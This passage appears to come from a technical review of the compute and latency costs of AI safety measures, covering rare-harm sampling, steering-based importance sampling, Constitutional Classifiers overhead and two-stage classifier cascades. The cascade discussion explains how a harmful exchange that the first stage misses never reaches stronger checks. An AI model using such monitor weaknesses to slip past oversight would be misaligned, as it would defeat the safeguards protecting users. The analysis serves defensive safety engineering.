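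Ordinary training runs of this size produce too few examples of harms rarer than that to learn from. If the policy produces some harm once in 10,000 responses, Chaudhary and colleagues' IMDB run of about 25,000 responses would contain two or three examples, with an 8% chance of none. Liu and colleagues' run of 2.56 million responses would contain about 256, or one every 39 updates.

Developers can get more examples of harm with the same amount of computing by sampling where harm is more common. Dai and colleagues did this by adding prompts from red-teamers after the first round. Chaudhary and colleagues took their gradual schedule from a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also deliberately samples more of the difficult conditions, but they adopted only the schedule.

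Testing for rare harmful outputs also takes many responses. About 30,000 responses give a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 event at least once, but estimating its frequency to within about 10% takes about 100 examples, which requires about a million responses. Angell and colleagues' brute-force test used more than 3 million responses for each of five models, or nearly 16 million in total.

Importance sampling brought the number down to 313,000 per model. Angell and colleagues create the unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which requires no training and no second set of weights. They calculate the vector from the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples. They chose the vector's strength and two other settings using 10% of the queries, then kept those settings for the rest.

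However, each response takes more computing than an ordinary one because the correction requires the response's probability under both versions of the model. In the worst case, this doubles the computing per response, so the estimated overall saving would be only 5- to 10-fold, before counting the search for good settings.

### Delay when the system is in use

Training against the tail adds no delay for users, because it doesn't change the size of the policy. A risk-conditioned policy has about 1% more weights in the form of adapters. If the share is fixed in advance, the operator can merge the adapters into the original weight matrices once and eliminate the extra weights.

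Filters and selection methods run while the user waits. Choosing among ten candidates takes about ten times as much generation as producing a single answer. With enough processors, the developer can generate the candidates in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest one, but the developer still pays for all ten. DARC's substitute for human ratings multiplies the computation again, because rewording each of ten candidates five times adds another 50 texts to generate and score.

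In Anthropic's published measurements, the first version of its deployed safety classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the later system needs 40 times less computing than a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. That single classifier was a newer design than the 2025 version, so dividing 23.7% by 40 would not give the later system's overhead.

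Much of the saving comes from the system's two-stage design, known as a cascade. If the first classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a fraction $p$ of exchanges reaches the second, the average cost is

$$\bar c=c_1+p\,c_2.$$

Suppose the first classifier uses 5 units of compute per request, the second uses 100, and 10% of requests reach the second. The average is then 15 units, 85% less than running the second classifier on every request. Even if the first classifier used no compute, the average would be 10 units, only a tenfold reduction. A 40-fold reduction therefore requires sending fewer requests to the second classifier, reducing the compute it uses per request, or both.

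The first stage in the final system is close to free, because the language model has already computed the activations that the probe reads.

Some users can wait a long time even when the average delay is low. If the first stage takes 10 milliseconds, the second takes 300, and one exchange in ten reaches the second stage, the average delay is 40 milliseconds, but one user in ten waits 310. The cascade also misses any harmful exchange that its first stage misses. If the first stage passes on 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 94%. Developers therefore set the first threshold low and accept more traffic in the second stage.

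The same arrangement could make an ensemble practical as a filter. One cost model would score every response, and four others would score only the 10% that looked most suspicious. This averages 1.4 scores per response instead of 5. But a harmful response that the first model badly underestimates would never reach the other four. Sending them a random 1% of the remaining responses as well would add less than 0.04 scores per response, and would at least show how often this happens.
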